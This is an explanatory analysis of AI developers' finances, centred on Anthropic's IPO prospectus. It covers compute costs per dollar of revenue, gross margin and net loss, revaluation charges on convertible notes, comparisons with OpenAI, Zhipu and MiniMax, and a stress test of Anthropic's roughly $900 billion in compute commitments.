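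The reported split of compute costs between customers and researchers also depends on how a company assigns those costs to each job. When half of the capacity costs much more than the rest, as it did for Anthropic in the third quarter, a company that charges every job the average price will report a different split from one that charges each job for the particular chips it ran on.

Some uses are also hard to classify. Inference includes more than serving customers, because developers also run finished models to test them, to generate training examples for the next model and to help their own programmers write code. In one common form of training, a model writes thousands of answers and a program scores them, so for much of the time the chips do the same work they would do for a customer.

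For these reasons, the ratio of total compute to revenue is firmer evidence than the split between customer and research compute. The split still matters for judging whether the business could support itself, because compute for customers rises with sales, while the company could, at least in principle, spend less on research.

### OpenAI's bill in 2025

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors, or $2.60 spent for every dollar earned. Anthropic's total costs that year were about $2.70 or more per dollar of revenue. By this rough comparison, the two companies spent at similar rates, though OpenAI was almost three times as large.

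Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, received nearly $17 billion, close to half of that total and about $1.30 for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's compute spending could be higher, because it also buys capacity elsewhere, or lower, because Microsoft has been entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue in addition to payment for computing. Anthropic spent $2.01 on compute per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about $1.45 in the last quarter.

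Unless OpenAI was selling its services for less than they cost to deliver, its cost of revenue was no more than its $13.07 billion of revenue. Microsoft's share of that cost was 81%, so at most $10.6 billion of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft went to serving users. At least $6 billion or so must then have been for something else, probably research computing. The amount spent on other things could be much larger, because the $10.6 billion limit assumes OpenAI made no gross profit.

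The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI records some sales through partners net of the partners' share, which makes its revenue lower and its ratio higher than under Anthropic's method. OpenAI's full-year figure for 2025 is also a poor guide to its position in autumn 2026, given that Anthropic's ratio fell by two thirds between the end of 2025 and June 2026.

### Three ways to reach the same ratio

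A company's compute cost per dollar of revenue can fall because it runs models more cheaply, raises its prices, or adds customers faster than it adds research. In each of the following three versions of Tern's next year, compute falls from 90 to 80 cents per dollar of revenue.

| | Last year | Cheaper inference | Higher prices | More customers, same research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens sold (trillion) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
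| Price per million tokens | $10.00 | $10.00 | $11.25 | $10.00 |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $3.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Revenue ($ million) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| Compute for customers ($ million) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Compute for research ($ million) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

An investor who sees only revenue and total compute can't tell whether Tern reduced the computing it needs per token or raised its prices. If it found a way to use a third less computing per token, it could keep the saving, though it might have to pass it on to the law firms if a rival makes the same discovery. If it raised prices, the law firms are paying Tern 12.5% more for the same letters and may leave when a competitor charges less.

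If Tern only gains customers, each sale brings in the same revenue and uses the same compute as before. The ratio improves because the same research bill is spread over more sales, and the improvement lasts only as long as research spending stays flat. If rivals release better models and Tern has to raise research compute by 20%, in line with its sales, its compute bill becomes $21.6 million on revenue of $24 million, and the ratio returns to 90 cents per dollar of revenue.

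Tern could also have reached 80 cents by cutting research compute from $12 million to $10 million and changing nothing else. The ratio would be the same, but Tern might have an outdated model a year later.

Real companies do several of these things at once. At Anthropic, research spending rose sharply, but revenue clearly grew faster. In the first half of 2026 the company spent about $6 billion or more on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers, over two and a half times its entire compute bill for the first half of 2025. Research still became much smaller relative to sales, which rose fourteenfold.

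The filing contains less evidence about the other two causes. Anthropic cut prices in the third quarter, so higher list prices are unlikely to have been a major cause by then. But customers may have moved from cheap models to more capable, expensive ones, which would raise the average price per token even as the price of every model fell. Inference has probably become cheaper too, but we can't estimate by how much without the number of tokens.

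Cheaper inference alone would not reduce compute costs per dollar of revenue much further. If Anthropic could have served its customers for nothing in the first half of 2026, its compute costs would have fallen from 55 cents per dollar of revenue to about 40 cents. To go lower, its revenue would have to keep growing faster than its research compute, or it would have to spend less on research.

### Reporting tokens like barrels of oil

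Anthropic's filing leaves out the first three rows of Tern's table: tokens sold, price per token and cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require companies to disclose these figures. They also want companies to disclose how much of their contracted computing capacity has arrived and how much is in use. The equivalent figures for an airline would be the number of planes delivered and the share of seats filled.

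They take the oil and gas industry as their example. The SEC already makes producers publish their output, average selling prices for oil and for gas, and average cost per barrel, with gas converted into equivalent barrels. Every producer must use the same definitions, so an investor can see whether an oil company's profit rose because it pumped more, because the market price went up or because its wells became cheaper to run. These three causes are similar to the three explanations for Tern's ratio.

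Strauss and O'Reilly argue that AI developers need a common definition of a token for the same reason. Existing SEC rules could largely settle their separate complaint about Anthropic's dealings with its cloud partners, but token reporting would need new standards written for the industry. They think the timing matters because other developers preparing to go public will treat Anthropic's filing as a precedent. Investors today can see that Anthropic's revenue is growing very quickly but can't work out whether the capacity behind it will earn a return.

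One objection to publishing cost per token is that it is a trade secret. If a rival knew, for example, that Anthropic spent $2 to serve tokens it sold for $10, it would know how far it could cut prices before Anthropic would lose money by matching them. Large customers would use the same number to bargain. Parekh expects OpenAI to use the finances disclosed in Anthropic's prospectus to set its own prices, even though the prospectus gives only company-wide totals.

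AI developers have more to fear from disclosure than oil producers do, because they set their own prices, while oil producers sell into a world market where none of them sets the price. This weakens the analogy, and it makes the case for publishing costs weaker than the case for publishing volumes. It isn't decisive, though, because developers already publish list prices per token, and competitors who run similar models on similar chips can make a decent guess at the costs. Competitors could do little against any one product with an annual average across all of a company's models, but investors could still use it to see whether inference was getting cheaper.

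The second objection is that the same document can be a different number of tokens in two systems, because each developer chooses how its models break up text. Suppose one model splits a contract into 10,000 tokens and charges $5 per million, while another splits it into 13,000 and charges $4 per million. The second model is 20% cheaper per token, but reading the contract costs 5.2 cents with it and 5 cents with the first.

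Companies could make their token counts comparable by adopting a common definition, such as the amount of ordinary text processed, but this would not account for differences in what the tokens are for. Developers charge much more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, and less still for text stored from an earlier request. Some models also work through a problem in thousands of tokens, which the customer pays for, before giving a short answer. A strong model may cost three times as much per token but finish the job in a quarter of the tokens, making it the cheaper choice even though its average price per token looks high.

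Oil varies in grade and gas is a different fuel, but producers can convert gas into barrels of oil equivalent because both contain measurable energy. There is no agreed measure of how much useful work a token represents, so comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI would stay rough even with a common definition, especially if one sold mostly long programming jobs and the other mostly short chats.

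Comparing a company with its own past is much easier. Anthropic claimed that its underlying efficiency improved in the third quarter. Investors could have checked this if the company had separately reported the amounts of text its models read and wrote each quarter, with the revenue and serving cost for each, although changes in its customers or models could still have made the trend less clear.

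## Gross margin, operating profit and net loss

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, a gross margin of about 85%, an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The last four figures differ in which costs are subtracted from revenue.

### Four measures on one income statement

| January–June 2026 | $ billion | Measure |
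| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.29 | |
| Cost of revenue | −2.4 | |
| Gross profit | 13.9 | Gross margin of 85% |
| Research and development | −9.7 | |
| Sales, administration and other running costs | −4.9 | |
| Operating loss | −0.69 | Operating margin of −4% |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar securities | −72.39 | |
| Everything else, including interest | −7.67 | |
| Net loss | −80.75 | |

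Kahn reported the cost of revenue and a $9.7 billion figure that is most likely the whole research budget, including pay. Rijo reported the revenue, the operating loss and the net loss. The lines for sales and administration and for everything else are the remainders after subtracting the known items.

Gross margin and operating profit mean the same here as in Tern's accounts. Net profit or loss also includes items outside the business of selling AI, such as interest, taxes and changes in the value of securities.

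The table leaves out adjusted operating income because accounting rules don't define it. To calculate it, a company starts from its operating result and adds back costs it considers misleading. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Adding back those two items, about $2.3 billion in the half-year, turned a $0.7 billion operating loss into a $1.6 billion adjusted profit.

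Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but employees would want higher salaries without the shares. Each new share also leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The adjusted figure is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's staff cost.

Leaked figures for Anthropic's adjusted margin were lower than the published ones. In August, 格隆汇's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), an article from a Chinese investment site, put the second-quarter margin at about 5%, while Anthropic's prospectus put it at 19%. For the third quarter, Bloomberg's leaked figure was 11% and the published one was 15%. The 5% was even lower than Anthropic's second-quarter operating margin with nothing added back, which was 8%. It may have been an early estimate or used another definition.

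### Checking the 85%, and what it leaves out

Kahn's $2.4 billion cost of revenue is 14.7% of revenue, which leaves a gross margin of 85.3%. The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo also reported an 85% margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. A margin that rounds to 85% requires a cost of revenue between $2.36 billion and $2.52 billion, and Kahn's figure falls within that range.

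Gross margin excludes research expenses, which are four times the cost of revenue. It may also exclude the cost of serving people who use Claude for free and of running models for testing. Anthropic's total compute cost for the half-year was $8.9 billion, of which at most $2.4 billion was included in cost of revenue. If $1 billion of the rest was spent on free users, and Anthropic counted it as a cost of revenue, the gross margin would be 79%.

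The gross margin also excludes fees to cloud companies. Before the filing, the Financial Times had reported a margin above 80%, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, noted that this figure excluded payments to distribution partners. If the fees were still 16% of marketplace sales, as Reuters estimated for 2025, they came to about $1.25 billion in the half-year. Counting them as a cost of revenue would lower the gross margin to about 78%.

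Even 78% is far above what outsiders expected. PitchBook (2026) estimated from compute data that Anthropic's margin in the second quarter was about 44%. Investors had seen company projections that showed the margin rising from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. For 2025, the research institute Epoch AI used the 40% margin The Information had reported, which implies that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference to earn $4.5 billion in revenue.

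These figures imply that Anthropic's cost of serving customers fell from 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 15 cents in early 2026. Part of that fall could come from accounting, since Anthropic decides how to divide the cost of shared chips between customers and research. But that choice doesn't affect total compute spending, which fell from about $1.61 per dollar of revenue to 55 cents. Relative to revenue, total compute costs fell by about two-thirds and serving costs by three-quarters, so most of the improvement looks real.

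Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, calls Anthropic's use of the word "profitability" stretched. He had argued earlier in his newsletter, in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (Where's Your Ed At), that the company could not have made its services profitable to run within six months, especially as inference in 2025 had cost 23% more than planned. The prospectus is strong evidence against that claim. The half-year accounts are unaudited, but Anthropic is legally liable for them, and no plausible accounting for free users or partner fees would turn an 85% margin negative. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) had concluded in June that inference earns a positive gross margin, but warned that prices and margins were far from settled.

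### How a rising valuation produced most of an $80.7 billion loss

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose Tern is worth $100 million in January, when an investor lends it $10 million and can swap the loan for a tenth of the company. By December, new investors value Tern at $500 million, so the note is worth $50 million. If Tern carries the note at its current value, it must record the $40 million increase as a loss.

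Tern's gross margin is still 60% and its operating loss is still $10 million, but its net loss is $50 million, two and a half times its revenue. The other $40 million is a non-cash loss caused by the rise in Tern's valuation since January.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in late May, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by the investor research firm Sacra. The increase led to a $72.4 billion charge on the company's notes and similar securities. The same kind of charge accounted for $21.9 billion of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. The net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, up from $25.1 billion a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

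The charge reflects a real loss to Tern's original owners. They gave up a tenth of the company for $10 million, and that tenth is now worth $50 million. If they had waited, they could have kept the difference. The loss doesn't affect whether Tern can pay its staff or its chip supplier.

A fall in valuation has the opposite effect and produces a gain. If Tern's valuation then dropped to $300 million, the note would be worth $30 million and Tern would record a gain of $20 million. With the same $10 million operating loss, it would report a net profit of $10 million even though its prospects had worsened. Once the investor converts the note into shares, Tern stops revaluing it.

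Mowshowitz dismisses Anthropic's $80 billion loss because he considers its notes effectively converted already. He is right about $72.4 billion of the loss, or 90%. Anthropic also had $7.7 billion of other net charges below the operating line. That figure is after interest income, so the charges themselves were larger. The $7.7 billion is eleven times the operating loss and deserves more attention than it has received.

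A net loss like this is a poor measure of whether the business works. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quoted Reuters' figure of a $42 billion net loss for 2025 and wrote that anyone who believed Anthropic was now profitable was as crazy as the company. Anthropic's operating loss that year was a little over $8 billion, so most of the $42 billion arose below the operating line. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show a similar pattern, with a net loss of $60.4 billion that capefearadvisors attributes largely to revaluing securities. Gruber also predicted that Anthropic would leak claims of profit to the press but never put them in writing, but four weeks later Anthropic included an adjusted profit in its prospectus.

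### Why cash came in during a loss-making half-year

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months, about $4.6 billion more than the operating result. Roughly half of the difference is the $2.3 billion of non-cash share pay and charitable charges. Another $1.1 billion is interest on its bank balance, which Kedrosky (2026) reported in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. Most of the remaining $1.2 billion or so probably comes from timing, such as customers paying in advance and supplier bills that weren't yet due.

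Anthropic's interest income exceeded its operating loss, but Kedrosky says this income will disappear as the company spends its cash.

Tully noted with surprise that Anthropic spent only $482 million of the $3.9 billion on equipment and buildings. Most companies with large data-centre needs would have spent far more, but Anthropic was renting nearly everything. That is about to change, so both Kedrosky and Zitron argue that the first half of 2026 makes the company's finances look their best. Operating cash flow excludes equipment purchases, so it can look healthy while a company spends heavily on equipment.

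### From a $974 million profit to a $567 million loss

The second quarter of 2026 brought Anthropic's first operating profit, as Williams (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. It lasted one quarter.

| $ billion | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| All operating expenses | 6.40 | 10.58 | 17.52 |
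| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating income | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The first-quarter result is the half-year loss minus the second quarter's profit, and the adjusted income comes from multiplying each margin by revenue.

Revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, while expenses grew by $6.9 billion, including $4.3 billion for compute. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to its $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for its donation matching programme, which adds to employees' gifts to charity. The charge is non-cash, so Anthropic presumably pays its share in stock or will pay it later.

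The donation charge and the short-term compute premium were each large enough to decide whether the quarter ended in profit. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. If the short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term capacity would have, the premium was about $1.7 billion, and without it the company would have made $1.1 billion.

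The donation charge depends on how much employees give and how Anthropic values its matching gifts, and it has nothing to do with the cost of running models. The compute premium is part of that cost and could recur. Adjusted operating income excludes the donation charge but includes the premium, so it is the more useful of the two operating measures for this quarter. On that measure, profit rose slightly in dollars while the margin fell by four percentage points.

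The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic's operating result fell short of that, but its adjusted profit was more than double the forecast. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished the forecast, wrote that it assumed very fast revenue growth, much higher gross margins, and costs that rise far more slowly than revenue. The forecast was wrong about costs, which rose 66% in the quarter while revenue rose 47%.

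Zitron's newsletter had argued that the second-quarter profit depended on compute at a temporarily reduced rate, and that at full price Anthropic's costs would again rise in line with its revenue. Third-quarter results partly support this, since more expensive compute helped wipe out the operating profit. But compute costs rose back only to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with $2.51 at the start of 2025. If costs had risen in line with revenue over that period, the ratio would not have fallen.

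### Zhipu and MiniMax

The Hong Kong prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax contain the same kinds of figures on a much smaller scale. Zhipu sells models mainly to businesses, while MiniMax gets much of its revenue from consumer apps.

| | Zhipu, January–June 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 191 million yuan (about $27 million) | $53 million |
| Gross margin | 50% | 23% |
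| Research and development | 1.59 billion yuan (about $220 million) | $180 million |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) | $512 million |

Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on research, and a little over 70% of that went to computing, so it spent about six times its revenue on research compute. Anthropic spent at most 40 cents on research compute per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and less if part of the compute outside cost of revenue served free users.

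MiniMax's gross margin was negative in 2023, when it spent more on running its apps than it earned from them. The margin has since risen to 23%, but that leaves only $12 million of gross profit against $180 million of research spending. Zhipu's margin fell from 56% in 2024 to 50%. Chinese developers also have to compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and this limits what they can charge.

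MiniMax's accounts also show how revaluing investors' preferred shares affects net loss. Its adjusted loss for the nine months, which excludes those changes in value and share-based pay, was $186 million, just over a third of its net loss. After the company listed and its share price rose, it reported a net loss of about $1.9 billion for all of 2025, on revenue of $79 million, and an adjusted loss of about $250 million.

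By August 2026 Zhipu's annualised revenue had reached about $1 billion, all of it from companies and programmers who pay for access to its models and coding plans, 格隆汇 reported. In early 2025 it was about $54 million. These figures don't show whether research costs grew as fast as revenue, which decides whether any of these companies can make money.

### Whether each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an optimistic answer in August 2025, in an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He suggested treating each model as if it were a company of its own. The argument runs as follows:

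1. A model earns more over its life than it costs to train and run.
2. The next model costs several times as much to train, and the developer pays for it while the current model is still on sale.
3. The accounts deduct the cost of training when the developer spends the money, before the new model has earned anything.
4. So the developer reports growing losses even though every model it has released made a profit.

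Amodei illustrated this with a round-number example in which each model earns twice its training cost the following year and each new model costs ten times as much to train as the last.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Training the next model | Company's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

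The 2023 model cost $0.1 billion and earned $0.2 billion. The 2024 model cost $1 billion and earned $2 billion. If the 2025 model earns $20 billion in 2026, the company makes $10 billion if it spends another $10 billion on training, but loses $80 billion if it spends $100 billion. An investor therefore has to believe that training costs will eventually stop growing faster than revenue, an assumption the four steps don't include.

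The table leaves out the cost of running the models. With that included, a model pays for itself only if its revenue multiplied by its gross margin exceeds its training cost. When revenue is twice the training cost, the margin has to be above 50%. At the 40% reported for Anthropic in 2025, a model that cost $1 billion to train and brought in $2 billion would have returned only $0.8 billion. At 85% it would return $1.7 billion. Whether models pay for themselves can therefore change from one year to the next as margins change, even if the ratio of revenue to training cost stays the same.

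A rough check of Anthropic's accounts shows the pattern Amodei described. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $9.0 billion left after serving customers and paying for sales and administration. That was nearly twice the roughly $4.7 billion it spent in all of 2025 on compute for everything except serving customers. Adding researchers' pay, offices and every other 2025 running cost except serving customers brings the total to roughly $10 billion, which Anthropic would have earned back by about the end of July 2026. But it spent $9.7 billion on research in the first half of 2026, which left it with an operating loss of $0.7 billion.

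Whether models keep passing this check depends partly on how long each one goes on earning. Kedrosky found in the prospectus that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released within the previous six months. So a model has perhaps two or three quarters to repay its cost before customers switch to newer ones. If the new models kept 55% of their revenue after serving and selling costs, as the company did overall in the first half, they contributed at least $7.5 billion in the third quarter. The real share was probably lower because compute cost more. The models could still repay the first half's $9.7 billion of research within about two quarters, but a weak release would not repay its research cost that quickly.

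A model's short life also weakens the case for treating it as a separate company. A company can decide not to expand, but if Anthropic stopped training new models, its customers would presumably leave for a rival's better one within a year, taking the existing model's revenue with them. Much of the money spent on the next model is therefore closer to a cost of staying in business than to an investment in growth, which makes the company's overall result the fairer measure. The main disagreement is over how much of the research budget is needed just to keep up, and no developer has published an estimate.

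Profit calculations can also leave out the cost of experiments and unreleased models. Suppose Tern spent $3 million on the final training run for the model it sells and $9 million on experiments, including a model it never released. If the released model brings in $8 million after serving costs, that covers its final training run nearly three times over but not the full $12 million spent on research compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, so counting only the final training runs of released models would leave out most of the cost.

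*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Epoch AI, 2026) applies the wider definition to GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced with a newer version after about four months. It estimates that GPT-5 earned about $3 billion in gross profit over that time, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch, so by that count GPT-5 did not pay for itself. Anthropic's 2025 research did pay for itself by the equivalent measure, because the company's revenue grew much faster and its margin was much higher.

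Future training costs are harder to judge. Galileo Research (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports confidential projections from before the filing in which Anthropic's training costs peak at about $30 billion a year and OpenAI's at $121 billion in 2028. Anthropic spent at most $6.5 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, or $13 billion a year, so a $30 billion peak would be a little over twice the current level. That projection may already be out of date, because Anthropic has since promised suppliers $69.8 billion for the twelve months after September, nearly all of it for compute, and warned investors in the prospectus to expect that "our losses will continue".

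Williams points out that demand for Anthropic's products might be nearing saturation, which would slow revenue growth. In Amodei's example, this would hurt the newest model most, because each generation costs ten times as much as the one before. The 2023 and 2024 models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, before the cost of running them. The 2025 model cost $10 billion. If it earned $8.9 billion, 11% less than it cost, it would cancel that profit.

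## Compute bills already committed for future years

Anthropic had committed to pay $900.9 billion for computing as of the amendment of 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments run until 2045 and some of the contracts let Anthropic leave early, so the total is a poor guide to what it would have to pay if demand for Claude fell.

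### What a buyer owes if it stops using the capacity

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. Suppose Tern signs four, each worth up to $5 million a year for four years. Its law firm customers then leave, and Tern needs none of the capacity.

| Contract | What Tern still owes |
| --- | --- |
| Cancelable on 90 days' notice | About $1.2 million |
| Non-cancelable, billed by use | Nothing |
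| Non-cancelable and take-or-pay | $20 million |
| Non-cancelable lease of chips | $20 million, but Tern has the chips for four years |

Tern can't end a non-cancelable contract, but it can still owe nothing if it pays only for what it uses. A take-or-pay clause creates a bill by setting a minimum payment whether or not Tern uses the capacity. A lease gives Tern control of particular machines, so it can find another use for them or, if the lease allows, rent them out.

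Anthropic's largest cloud contracts, with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are non-cancelable and take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. However, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic can end any of the three if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and can drop parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver them. Anthropic also pays only as the suppliers hand over the capacity. If a data centre opens a year late, Anthropic doesn't pay for the missing year, but if it opens on time, Anthropic has to pay even if customers have gone elsewhere.

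Other contracts are less firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) describes $213.8 billion of agreements that a party may be able to end, or that begin only once certain conditions are met. A supplier might first have to raise money, find a site or get permits. Without those agreements, the total in the 2 November amendment falls from $895.4 billion to $681.6 billion.

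### Why the published totals range from $475 billion to $900 billion

In its October filing, Anthropic left the total for its future compute commitments blank. Reporters added up the parts and got different answers. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* tallied recent deals, while others worked from different passages of the prospectus.

| Total | Who counted it | What it includes |
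| --- | --- | --- |
| $475 billion | Kahn, 26 October | Cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $517 billion | The Information | Deals signed over eleven months |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully, 27 October | Seven large contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
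| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, 26 October | The $475 billion plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, including some signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same measure, eight days later |

Adding up the commitments in Anthropic's October filing also gives a total of about $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, both as of 30 June. Agreements that Anthropic signed or changed later added about $245 billion. The three figures add up to $832 billion, but the newsletter warned that the filing's measures overlap, so the total counts some contracts twice.

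Anthropic's own total is the best one to use, because the company knows every contract and which ones overlap. It is much larger than Tully's $630 billion, probably because it covers every agreement, including those for buildings and power, rather than only the seven biggest. It leaves out $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, which would bring the total above $1 trillion.

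Nearly all of this is new. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had committed to $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, about $105 billion in total.

### Who Anthropic has agreed to pay

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Take-or-pay, raised from $114.5 billion in a week |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Take-or-pay |
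| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Take-or-pay |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs through 2029, with a 90-day exit |
| Lessors of chips | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Disclosed by Akamai |
| CoreWeave | $6.8 billion | Disclosed in a CoreWeave press release |

In April, Anthropic announced an expanded deal with Amazon, priced at more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

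The five-year chip leases are probably the ones arranged through Broadcom, since Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's Broadcom equipment leases last five years. They could total more than $125.2 billion. AIStockWire counted $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, and the three cloud minimums make up $276.2 billion of that. The remaining $165 billion or so is likely mostly chip leases, including interest and newer deals.

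The amounts in the table add up to about $540 billion, so the table leaves out at least $360 billion of Anthropic's total. Much of that is probably for data-centre buildings and electricity, which have the longest contracts. Some run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Anthropic also has to pay for the fuel at some gas-fired power plants, with no upper limit. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's electricity purchases.

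A 20-year power contract outlasts a five-year chip lease by 15 years, so Anthropic would have to refill the same building with new chips three times to use the electricity it has promised to buy. It is betting on its need for computing in the 2040s, which is much harder to predict than its demand in 2027.

### Leasing the planes before selling the tickets

Anthropic is like the airline in Strauss and O'Reilly's comparison because it orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, while its customers can leave at short notice.

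Suppose an airline leases a plane that can carry 100,000 passengers a year at a fare of $150. Rent, crew and fuel cost $10 million a year, and the airline pays nearly all of that even if seats are empty.

| Seats filled | Revenue | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $12 million | $2 million profit |
| 60% | $9 million | $1 million loss |

An airline that loses a quarter of its passengers goes from a healthy profit to a loss. Its profit rises when more people fly, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic has so far benefited from the same effect.

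Anthropic's risk is lower than an airline's in some ways and higher in others. An empty seat is worthless once the plane takes off, but Anthropic can use idle chips for research, which may be valuable even though it brings in no cash that month. However, a plane can fly for 25 years and many airlines can use it, while a chip can fall far behind newer ones within a few years. Air travel also usually grows by a few percent a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, so its forecasts could be wrong by a much larger amount in either direction.

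Dario Amodei said at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little computing capacity, and that its revenue might not cover the bills if it bought too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects revenue to beat about nine times out of ten.

The policy is sensible, but he described it when Anthropic's commitments were around $105 billion, and they have since grown more than eightfold. Revenue has also grown enormously, so a cautious forecast would be far higher today than in 2025. Outsiders can't check whether the newer contracts meet the same standard, because Anthropic hasn't published its 10th-percentile forecast.

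### A stress test

If Anthropic paid its $895 billion of commitments in equal amounts over seven years, it would owe about $128 billion a year. That is nearly twice its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is $68 billion, based on $16.96 billion for the quarter. To keep compute at half of revenue, roughly its share in recent quarters, Anthropic would need revenue of $256 billion a year, almost four times the third-quarter rate.

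The seven-year period is an assumption, and it makes the near future look worse than it is. The November amendments include a payment schedule. This table uses the 10 November version and spreads the payments evenly within each period.

| Period | Committed payments | Average per year | Revenue needed to keep this at half of sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion | $141 billion |
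| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $234 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 32% in each of the next four quarters to reach $141 billion in the first period. It grew by 47% in the third quarter, so this is possible but hardly certain. The second period would be harder, since revenue would have to average nearly three times October's annualised $81 billion for more than three years. The number for 2031 onwards is small because Anthropic hasn't signed most of its contracts for those years yet, so it doesn't mean that computing will become cheap.

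These bills are minimums, and Anthropic has usually needed more capacity than it ordered, as it did in the third quarter. But keeping compute at half of sales is a stricter test than avoiding a cash crisis. For the first period, the table below adds the company's other running costs to its committed payments. Those costs come to about $23 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, excluding the donation charge.

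| Revenue for the year | Committed compute | Other running costs | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $54 billion (a third below October's rate) | $71 billion | $23 billion | −$39 billion |
| $81 billion (October's rate) | $71 billion | $23 billion | −$12 billion |
| $122 billion (half above October's rate) | $71 billion | $23 billion | $28 billion |

If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would lose about $12 billion over the year, which it could easily cover. Tully reported that it had $122 billion of cash and short-term investments. It also planned to raise another $56–63 billion by selling new shares, based on the share count and price range in its 17 November amendment. In later years, with revenue still at $81 billion and committed payments at $117 billion a year, the annual shortfall would be about $59 billion, and the cash, investments and share sale proceeds would last roughly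 three years.

These figures are rough because the other running costs include share-based pay, which uses no cash, and because Anthropic could cut its research staff or its prices in a slump. The test still shows that the contracts become dangerous if growth stops for several years, though one bad year would be manageable.

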